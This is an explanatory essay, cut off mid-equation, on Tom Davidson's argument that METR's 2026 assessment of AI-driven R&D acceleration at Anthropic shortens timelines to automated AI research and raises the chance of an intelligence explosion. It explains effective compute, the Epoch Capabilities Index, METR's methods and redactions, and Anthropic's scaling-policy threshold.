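# Tom Davidson's argument that METR's Anthropic report makes an intelligence explosion more likely

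## The argument in outline and the ideas it uses

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued that new evidence about the AI company Anthropic greatly shortens his "timeline", the time he expects to pass before AI systems can do all the work of AI research without human researchers. The evidence also moderately raises the chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI then improves AI and progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Davidson thinks many people have drawn the conclusion about timelines but missed the one about an intelligence explosion.

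The evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is now improving its AI about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI itself. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is an independent organisation that tests advanced AI systems and informs the public about their capabilities and risks. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which give it access to their models and let it use them for free in its research.

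Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the world could handle the arrival of very capable AI, and has worked for several years on how fast AI might improve once it does its own research. Davidson posted the first version of the argument on the discussion site LessWrong on 12 November 2026. The revised version, *Updates from METR report* (2026), appeared in Forethought's newsletter on 18 November.

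The revised version is more guarded. On 12 November Davidson wrote that AI is "already much better at AI research than I had realized". Six days later Davidson instead claimed a speed-up in research, conditional on taking METR's report at face value, and noted that the cause might be better help with coding, better performance at research itself, or something else. Davidson ended the first version by predicting that automated research would make AI progress two to three times faster even without an intelligence explosion, and added that "we can't handle that". The second version replaces the figure with "much faster" and omits the remark. Davidson also softened a claim about limits on computing power. Where the versions differ, the later one is the better guide to Davidson's view.

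### How AI models get better

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, at first by having the model predict huge amounts of text and later by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. This takes a lot of computing power, or compute, which engineers measure by counting arithmetic operations. A company can improve its models by spending more compute on training. It can also do research to find better methods, so that each operation improves the model more. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, lists data as a further ingredient, and points out that AI assistants speed up only the research and do not directly bring a company more chips or data.

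A company can measure how much its methods have improved by estimating how much compute the old ones would have needed to match its new model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented figures. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it trains a new one with 3 × 10^25 operations and improved methods. The company then works out that the 2025 methods would have needed about 10^26 operations to produce an equally good model, so the new methods have reduced the compute needed by a factor of a little over three.

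The same figures illustrate what forecasters call effective compute, which is the amount of compute the older methods would have needed to get the same results. Here effective compute rose tenfold. Additional hardware contributed a factor of three, and research contributed the remaining factor of about 3.3. The kind of intelligence explosion Davidson has in mind would have to come from research, because the test is whether progress accelerates while the amount of actual compute stays fixed.

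### Scientists and benches

Better methods come from experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and computers run the tests. A typical test might be to train a small model with one change to the method and see whether it learns faster than one trained without the change. Most ideas fail, and nobody knows which ones will until the tests have run.

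An AI company is much like a chemistry laboratory with ten chemists and ten benches. The chemists' work is the laboratory's research labour. Research labour counts quality as well as hours, so one excellent chemist may supply as much of it as three mediocre ones. In an AI company, it includes the work of both people and AI systems. The benches correspond to experiment compute, the computing power a company uses to test research ideas. Training compute is more like a separate factory that makes the finished product.

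Now the director hires ten more chemists and buys no benches. The laboratory gets more done, because the chemists can plan each experiment more carefully and drop weak ideas before they reach a bench. But it gets less than twice as much done, because chemists have to wait for benches. Research effort, the combined input of labour and experiment compute, has grown by a smaller proportion than the number of chemists. If the wait grows so long that one more chemist adds almost nothing, the laboratory has the equivalent of a compute bottleneck.

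Tadepalli uses a formula that puts rough numbers on this. It comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and makes software progress (the part of progress that comes from better methods) proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

Doubling both labour and compute doubles the rate of software progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so doubling the rate through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. The exponents and the form of the formula are one modeller's choices. In this formula, extra labour always helps somewhat, however scarce compute becomes. Economists also use formulas in which the gains from adding labour alone eventually run out, and much of the dispute about Davidson's argument is over which kind fits AI research.

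Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the research labour a company would have without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a hypothetical trade that illustrates the idea. A company would give up all its AI tools, and in return its technical staff would do four hours of work in every hour, without tiring, whether they were in meetings, thinking or writing code. If the company would be equally happy with or without the trade, its AI tools are giving it a labour uplift of four.

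The amount of code a company produces is easy to confuse with labour uplift. By Anthropic's count, its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. But coding is only part of a researcher's job, and researchers who can produce code more easily will write more of it for less important purposes. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, applied standard economic models to the eightfold rise, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. All the models gave an uplift from coding agents alone that was above two but well below eight. This is Kwa's personal conclusion, and others at METR disagree.

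The other is the speed-up in AI progress as a whole. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting group AI Futures Project stress that AI which makes progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger deal than AI which makes employees 1.7 times as productive. Experiments still have to wait for compute, and part of overall progress comes from growth in training compute, which better research tools do not directly speed up. Linch argues similarly that if the Manhattan Project's physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb. So if AI doubles the overall pace of progress, the labour uplift must be well above two.

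### A scale for capability

Davidson's argument also depends on measuring how capable models are and how fast that is changing. Single benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, work poorly for this over long periods, because a test hard enough to separate the best models this year may be too easy to separate them next year.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, builds it from 41 benchmarks. Many models have taken several of the same tests, and a statistical model is used to estimate from these overlaps how hard each test is relative to the others. Models score higher if they do well on the harder tests. Old and new models can then be placed on the same scale even if no single test is informative about both. The index is meant to measure broad ability, much as an IQ test is, so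 a specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its own field.

Epoch AI set an arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. The scale has no maximum. Epoch AI's table of scores lists the original GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162, with a 90% interval of about 159 to 166 for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174.

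Small differences in index scores should be given little weight. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, which can shift a model's score even when its own results have not changed. It has also replaced the statistical method, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains. The index also shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines, so if a developer tunes a model to do well on popular benchmarks, the score will overstate the model's ability.

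Epoch AI calls the index's scale linear, in the sense that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Other quantities that people care about do not rise linearly with it. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model can complete about half the time. A gain of 10 points therefore corresponded to roughly a quadrupling.

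The ECI is roughly logarithmic in time horizon, so each additional point multiplies the time horizon by about the same factor. Forecasters commonly assume the same about effective compute, so that each tenfold increase adds about as many points to a weak model as to a strong one. This is a working approximation, not part of Epoch AI's definition of the index. It implies that if a company's models gain points at a steady rate, their effective compute is already growing exponentially. A claim that the company's progress has accelerated therefore means that its models gain more points per year than they used to.

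Such a change has happened before. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. From then on, the best scores rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. METR measured Anthropic's progress on AECI, the company's internal version of the index. Davidson calls it ECI and mentions the difference in a footnote.

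### The feedback loop

With these terms in hand, Davidson's loop fits on one line:

higher ECI → more research labour → more research effort → higher ECI → …

A better model does more and better research work. Together with the available experiment compute, this extra work increases total research effort, which produces a still better model and starts the next round. Every AI company that uses its own models for research already has such a loop. People disagree about whether, if the company got no more compute, each round would come faster than the last or the gains would shrink until progress slowed.

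Davidson considers each link in turn and asks how METR's evidence should change one's view of it. Stage 1, the link from capability to labour, concerns how much additional quality-adjusted research work a company gets for each gain on the ECI. Davidson now believes this link is much stronger than he did before. Stage 2 is the link from labour to effort, where additional labour may have to wait for compute. Davidson thinks this link is slightly stronger than he did before, but he still finds it plausible that compute bottlenecks will hold research back later.

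Stage 3 is the link from research effort back to capability, which completes the feedback loop. Its strength depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, since researchers tend to pick the easy ones first and each further gain then takes more effort. Davidson's estimate of this strength has gone up "a bit". The size of the increase depends on what one believes about stage 1. Someone who doubts that AI labour caused Anthropic's speed-up needs another explanation for it, and one is that research effort produces more capability than people had thought.

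All three changes suggest that progress will accelerate. Davidson considers them together definite but not overwhelming evidence, and says, "It could still go either way." Lifland and colleagues went further based on the same report, which they named as the biggest single influence on their new forecasts. The title of their post refers to an intelligence explosion in 2027.

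## What METR found at Anthropic, and how it measured it

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, a little over eleven weeks. They did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work and held about fifteen interviews with employees, according to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it mostly used to analyse data.

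Anthropic also gave METR access to many of its records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) The list includes measurements from the main stages of training, the amount of training compute in each area, and benchmark scores for models that only Anthropic staff could use. It also includes the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of a future model's performance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also lists staffing data and employee surveys.

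METR called this access "unprecedented", but it had limits. Lorica notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. The assessment therefore relied a good deal on numbers that Anthropic had collected about itself. Anthropic also had some control over the assessment's scope, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. That question has little bearing on the speed of progress, and METR had not yet reached a conclusion on it.

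Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed two further reasons for caution. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. However, the team does not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. According to Mowshowitz, it had not expected much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for software progress Tadepalli uses, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

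### What Anthropic could redact

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

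A table in the assessment lists what METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR could not discuss key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how quickly Anthropic's methods are improving), or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, but it says the table and notes in the text cover all the redactions that were important for its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell which subjects the missing evidence concerns, but not how strong that evidence is.

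METR found the redacted material more informative than the published evidence, but it warns that much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remain significantly uncertain. Mowshowitz thinks the redacted evidence is stronger, and that METR is implying its public argument is only the part it had permission to make. He may be right, but the more informative evidence may not all support the same conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

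### Comparing two slopes

The central published measurement uses AECI scores plotted against time. METR compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR found Anthropic's recent rate of progress to be 1.9 times its earlier rate, which means Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate in a single year. The 1.9 is the ratio of two slopes. With invented figures, if Anthropic's models had gained 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year since, the ratio would be 1.9.

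METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this ratio. The interval reflects the uncertainty in the slopes due to scatter in the scores, assuming that the method is sound. Even its lower end is well above 1, the value that would mean no acceleration. So on METR's preferred analysis, random scatter is unlikely to explain the whole change.

The choice of method is a bigger worry, because METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative ways of doing the analysis. Fitting two lines to data like these involves deciding, for example, which models to count and where one period ends and the next begins. A ratio of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic had hardly sped up, and given that estimate's own margin of error, it might be compatible with no speed-up. A ratio of 2.9 would mean that Anthropic was making nearly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in three.

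The ratio also depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, a return to a more normal pace would look like acceleration. Bot Mutiny lists this among METR's reasons for thinking that the true acceleration could be lower. The earlier period was not slow for the industry as a whole, since it includes the arrival of reasoning models and the faster gains that followed, but Anthropic could still have progressed slowly for part of it.

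### Why other companies' models lower the estimate

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. One would make 1.9 the more trustworthy estimate, and the other would favor 1.4.

The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent gain since October 2025 is a correction to those figures and 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Competitors' scores would then overstate what their models can do, and adding them to the analysis would make it a worse guide to Anthropic's progress, so 1.9 could still be about right.

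In a year, a company working at 1.9 times the old rate does what used to take nearly two years, while one working at 1.4 times the old rate does what used to take about seventeen months. The lower figure would still be an important change in a field that was already moving quickly, but it is a much weaker reason to expect research to outpace its human researchers soon. METR's published evidence does not settle which explanation is correct.

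### The models outsiders cannot use

A company usually has unreleased models, and these are often its best. They matter to METR's estimate because the period since October 2025 is short, so a few recent scores can change the slope a lot.

The scores of Anthropic's internal models also help to distinguish a single jump in progress from a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz explains that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. In that case, later models would stay the same distance above the old trend, whereas a lasting acceleration would put each one further above it. The internal models' scores fit a lasting acceleration, and Mowshowitz thinks they rule out a single jump. Including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for one of its Haiku models,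 to METR's 1.9.

The distinction between a jump and a steeper slope matters to Davidson's argument because a one-off discovery could produce a jump without speeding up the next discovery, whereas a feedback loop should keep affecting the pace of progress. The internal scores therefore support Davidson more than the public ones do. However, a steeper slope could also have causes outside the loop, and the public cannot test the models whose scores make the difference.

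According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document that describes the model's abilities and risks), about six weeks before METR's own estimate. METR contributed partly by examining the company's internal evidence as an outside organisation and reaching a similar view.

### From the slope to an overall judgment

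METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is likely improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. This estimate is a judgment based on interviews and internal data, much of which Anthropic redacted, as well as on the line fits to scores that produced the 1.9 figure. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the judgment to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests that not all of them agreed.

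Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers the judgment highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The lower figure falls below the 95% interval for the slope, which starts at 1.5. This makes sense, because the interval cannot account for every way the index might be misleading. The true acceleration could also be higher than METR thinks, for instance if AI is closer to automating research than it appears.

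The restriction to "well-specified tasks" is important. These tasks, such as making a program pass a set of tests, have a clear goal and a checkable result. Much valuable work is less clearly defined. For example, a researcher may have to decide which question is worth asking, or notice that a successful experiment has measured the wrong thing. METR is uncertain how its benchmark results relate to broader real-world ability. The summary line of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) omits the restriction and states that Anthropic is developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year.

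Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that its best models already answer most of the questions correctly. The few remaining questions then determine most of the difference between models' scores, and some of these may be badly written or depend on luck. Combining tests in an index reduces the problem, but the index still needs to include hard tests.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

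Even a perfect measurement of the slope would not show why it changed. METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Lifland and colleagues quote the figure as "perhaps ≈80%".

The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, so it does not mean that AI does 80% of Anthropic's research. Suppose the rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8. Dividing the increase proportionally instead gives AI a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up from AI at 1.7. With the lower ratio of 1.4 and the same 80%, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3.

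These sums are approximate because the 1.9 describes the average pace since October 2025, while the 80% describes the acceleration at the time of the report. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Ajeya Cotra reads the report the same way in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), writing that a mixture of causes may have started the faster pace, but AI is probably the main reason it has continued. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report.

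Cotra also says that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. This makes the 80% harder to check than the 1.9 for readers outside the two organisations. They can examine the published scores behind the 1.9 and argue about where to draw the lines, but if they doubt the 80%, they must either trust METR's judgment or look for indirect evidence.

The claim is that AI already makes human researchers much more productive. Bot Mutiny reports that AI working entirely on its own was not yet producing major advances in the core of model training. However, Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" and thought it might do so soon.

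### Training compute and future bottlenecks

METR was much more confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the compute Anthropic used to train its models. Training compute may still have grown, but steady exponential growth would bring only a steady gain in points. Training compute could make the line steeper only by growing faster than before.

The finding removes an obvious rival explanation but leaves open the role of experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers experiment compute a likely cause, and later calculated that it would reduce AI's share to less than half. It is hard to tell how far METR's confidence about training compute depends on redacted figures. Bot Mutiny's list of subjects METR could not describe does not mention training compute, but the phrase "key intermediate measures" could include it.

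Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz describes the finding a little more strongly, as no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns, and adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis. This finding is more modest than a forecast that progress will accelerate, because a team may miss an obstacle that will become serious only when research is moving much faster. Anthropic's staff probably know most about obstacles in the near future, but even they have never run a company at that speed.

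This is perhaps the hardest of METR's conclusions for an outsider to assess. The scores support at least part of the argument about the past year. For the coming year, METR's conclusion is public, but the company's forecasts and the details of the bottlenecks METR considered are not. Davidson's argument about compute bottlenecks therefore needs support from other sources.

### The August risk report

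On 5 November, METR also published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assesses that section of the August edition. Anthropic's risk reports cover the dangers its models might pose, and this section considers what could go wrong as AI automates research. METR had access to a private version of the report and to the data it was already using for the main assessment.

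METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risks. But it thought those models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. These conclusions are compatible, since a warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before the danger becomes serious.

The public and private versions also gave rather different impressions of how much AI was speeding up research. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

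Brinsa reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the evidence could not distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. The public wording could be literally correct and still lead readers to think Anthropic was further from an important level than it was.

METR (2026) had earlier reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR accepted that conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but did not think the report adequately supported it. It objected, among other things, that an employee survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and that a summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked the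 possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. Its staff were measuring this kind of acceleration by the autumn.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting it. First, the company must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

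METR's findings nearly match these conditions. The policy concerns overall progress, while METR's main estimate is for well-specified tasks. The policy also compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from an earlier era, which may differ from the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. However, the second condition requires only a plausible connection to AI, so METR's guess of 80%, if accepted, would easily meet it. On 6 November, Cotra judged that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

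Anthropic was slightly more reserved that week, saying in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 on 10 November 2026, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

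This explanation limits how much the announcement can add to METR's evidence. The policy lets Anthropic meet the threshold just by expecting a doubling, so the company did not have to agree that AI had already doubled its rate of progress. The announcement does show that Anthropic takes a doubling seriously enough to apply its policy to it. Anthropic's expectation also rests partly on forecasts that METR saw and the public has not, so it is not an independent measurement of the acceleration.

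## Shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion are different claims

Davidson's claim about timelines is that AI will soon fully automate AI research. His claim about an intelligence explosion is that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence, even with compute held fixed. The second claim could be true or false whether full automation comes next month or in fifty years.

Davidson's test holds compute fixed. If a company used profits from automated research to buy ten times as many chips, its models might improve faster and faster, but that alone would not pass the test.

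### Soon or late, with or without an explosion

Suppose AI takes over all of a company's research in 2028, and each new model then finds the next improvement faster than the last one did. The time between equally large improvements might shrink from six months to four, then to less than three, and the company might reach superintelligence within a couple of years. (These figures are invented.) This is roughly what people mean when they talk about short timelines and an intelligence explosion together.

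Full automation could also come in 2028 without an explosion. Progress would speed up when a company replaced its researchers with a much larger AI workforce. It could then slow again if the AI researchers didn't improve fast enough to offset good ideas becoming harder to find, or if experiments had to wait for compute. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough for superintelligence, though he accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves.

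An intelligence explosion could come late. AI might become excellent at writing code and running experiments within two years but still need people to choose research directions until 2045. Once AI could also choose the directions, the feedback loop might be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating, and the AIs doing the research would probably have far more computing power than they would in 2028.

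Or full automation could come in 2045 and bring only a temporary burst of progress, if ideas or compute ran short. So someone can accept either of Davidson's claims and reject the other.

### Evidence for one claim or for both

Although neither claim implies the other, the same evidence can support both. Whether it does depends on why progress has sped up.

Faster growth in training compute is the clearest example of evidence for shorter timelines but not for an intelligence explosion. If Anthropic had simply begun to expand its training compute twice as fast, its models would have gained points more quickly and full automation would be nearer. But that would not be evidence about how fast AI can improve AI without new chips.

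Davidson's January 2023 model already separated these two routes. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that impressive demonstrations would persuade investors to fund bigger training runs, and that AI would separately speed up research. Both make progress faster, but only AI's help with research can sustain the feedback loop when compute is fixed. The argument for an explosion therefore depends heavily on METR's confidence that training compute did not cause the acceleration.

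The cause of faster progress matters less to the argument about timelines. A company that improves its models twice as fast will reach full automation sooner whether the extra pace comes from AI, new staff or more compute for experiments, as long as the pace lasts. For example, in one forecast, Lifland and colleagues extended the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and assumed that AI would not speed progress up any further. That forecast still put a milestone close to full automation much earlier than they had expected in August.

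Other evidence could change the odds of an explosion but barely affect timelines. Suppose someone showed that a shortage of compute would keep research from ever running more than three times as fast as it does now. A company might well automate its research before hitting that limit, so the expected date of automation would hardly change. But progress would be much less likely to then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

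Both claims become more likely if each gain in capability yields more research labour than people thought. Before full automation, the extra labour helps human researchers reach it sooner. Afterwards, each improvement in the AI adds more labour to the search for the next one. Davidson reads METR's report as evidence that gains do yield more labour. The report changes his view of an explosion less than his view of timelines, because an explosion also depends on the other two stages of the loop.

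### Less distance, at a higher speed

Davidson considers the case for shorter timelines "pretty clear". If METR is right, AI already speeds up research more than he expected, so less remains to be done before full automation. AI is also improving faster than he expected, so the rest will take less time.

An invented example shows how the two changes combine. A forecaster believes that AI needs another 28 points on the index to automate research fully and that the best models gain 14 points a year, so full automation is two years away. After reading METR's report, the forecaster decides that 20 points will be enough and that models now gain 27 a year, which reduces the wait to about nine months. The lower requirement alone would have reduced it to about 17 months, and the faster progress alone to a little over a year. None of these calculations assumes any further acceleration.

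METR's published measurements directly support the claim that AI is progressing faster. The claim that less progress remains before full automation is harder to establish, because nobody knows what score on the index corresponds to full automation. Davidson has to infer it from how useful AI already is.

Davidson first wrote that AI is much better at AI research than he had realised. If so, less of a researcher's job remains for AI to learn, and the finishing line is nearer. But he later claimed only a bigger speed-up, which a company could get from coding help while AI remained as far as ever from doing the rest of a researcher's job. In that case, the forecaster in the example would keep the original 28 points and expect to wait a little over a year instead of nine months. That is still half the original wait, so the weaker claim leaves a strong case for shorter timelines, but it removes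 one of the two reasons for them.

### How surprising the result was

How much people should change their forecasts depends partly on what they expected before. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 15 to 30% this year. METR's figures imply a speedup of about 70%.

Forecasters who expected rapid progress were surprised too. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts from a detailed model of AI progress. Even under the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. A speedup that large then seemed to have happened, which gave the group reason to suspect the model itself, and they looked for its errors.

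Anthropic does not seem to have expected a doubling so soon either. In April, Redwood Research quoted the company's estimate that doubling overall progress with AI's help would require "roughly an order of magnitude" more uplift than it was seeing at the time. Redwood Research thought much less uplift would be enough.

Mowshowitz was not surprised and changed his views only slightly. He argues that people inside the AI companies had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating, and that anyone who now has to change their views substantially was mistaken before. He may be right, but the companies' statements were hard to check, and METR's assessment gave sceptics a better reason to believe them.

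How surprising the report is also depends on which of METR's estimates is right. Under the lower one, which includes other developers' models, AI's contribution would be about 30%, the top of Greenblatt's range. Someone who trusts that estimate has much less reason to revise a forecast like his.

### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic has published a more direct measure of how close it is to automating its research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their compute, and how well people oversee AI agents. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

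Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated this trend in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He concluded that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that the company would "plausibly" be near full automation by the end of that year. Lifland and colleagues got a similar date by extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how much of its work was at each level of AI automation.

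These forecasts rest on a rapid change over a short period, so they depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches half of the work in early 2027 and all of it in early 2028. An S-shaped curve, which often describes how a new technology replaces an old one, would pass 90% in early 2027. But progress might stall at 60 or 80% if the remaining work is the hardest.

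The measure also leaves room for doubt. Leading a project under supervision is less than doing it without people, and the models' estimates of their own contributions may be wrong. The share can also rise without Claude taking over any existing work, if researchers give it many small projects that nobody would have done before. People would then still lead the projects that matter most. The rise since February is too big to dismiss, but it is better evidence of a large increase in delegation than of a particular date for full automation.

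Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that the top tenth of OpenAI researchers by AI use were using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day in early summer and more than $7,000 worth by late August. That shows how much AI work researchers wanted, but spending seven times as much may not produce seven times as many useful results.

### Choosing which ideas to pursue

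METR's estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks. Full automation also requires AI to decide which ideas deserve an experiment and when to give up on one. If AI learned to code and do everything else within nine months but needed three years to learn to make these decisions well, full automation would still be three years away.

On 20 November, METR published tests of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The tests included more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people much longer than those in METR's earlier set. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),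 a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing an evaluation is close to real AI research, so this is a serious reason to doubt that full automation is only months away. But Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

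An experiment at Anthropic gives a more favourable picture of AI's judgment. The company took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Claude's success rate as 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article is unclear about whether success meant choosing better than the researcher or only as well. Either way, choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project, since someone has already decided what question to ask.

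Patel argues that the lack of judgment may not matter much. He grants that AI has made most of its progress in mathematics on problems with clear goals, and has shown little ability to invent new fields. Yet it has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, without that ability. Patel thinks skill at solving problems with clear goals is even more valuable in AI research, because AI companies want methods that work, whether or not they deepen anyone's understanding. They can gain a great deal by trying huge numbers of ideas and combining known ones. His example is the transformer, the design published in 2017 that most modern language models use. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

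But the combination is easier to see in hindsight. In 2015 a researcher would have had to pick it out from many others that looked about as promising, and testing them all would have taken compute. An AI with poor judgment can compensate by running more experiments, but only while each one takes little compute. So Patel's argument better supports the claim that AI will greatly speed up research than the claim that it will soon replace every human researcher.

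More testing may not settle the date quickly. Automatic checks work well for code and mathematics, but it can take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers who ran the November tests, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

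## When progress accelerates with compute held fixed

If a company has fully automated its research and buys no more chips, each better model gives it more research labour, but the next improvement is also harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger.

Economists weigh the two with an equation from Charles Jones's 1995 paper on how research drives economic growth. The equation uses only school algebra, and its parts correspond closely to Davidson's three stages.

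### The growth equation

Call the level of the company's software A. "Software" here covers all its methods for making and running models. A doubles when better methods let the company get as much from its compute as it used to get from twice the amount. The equation is

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

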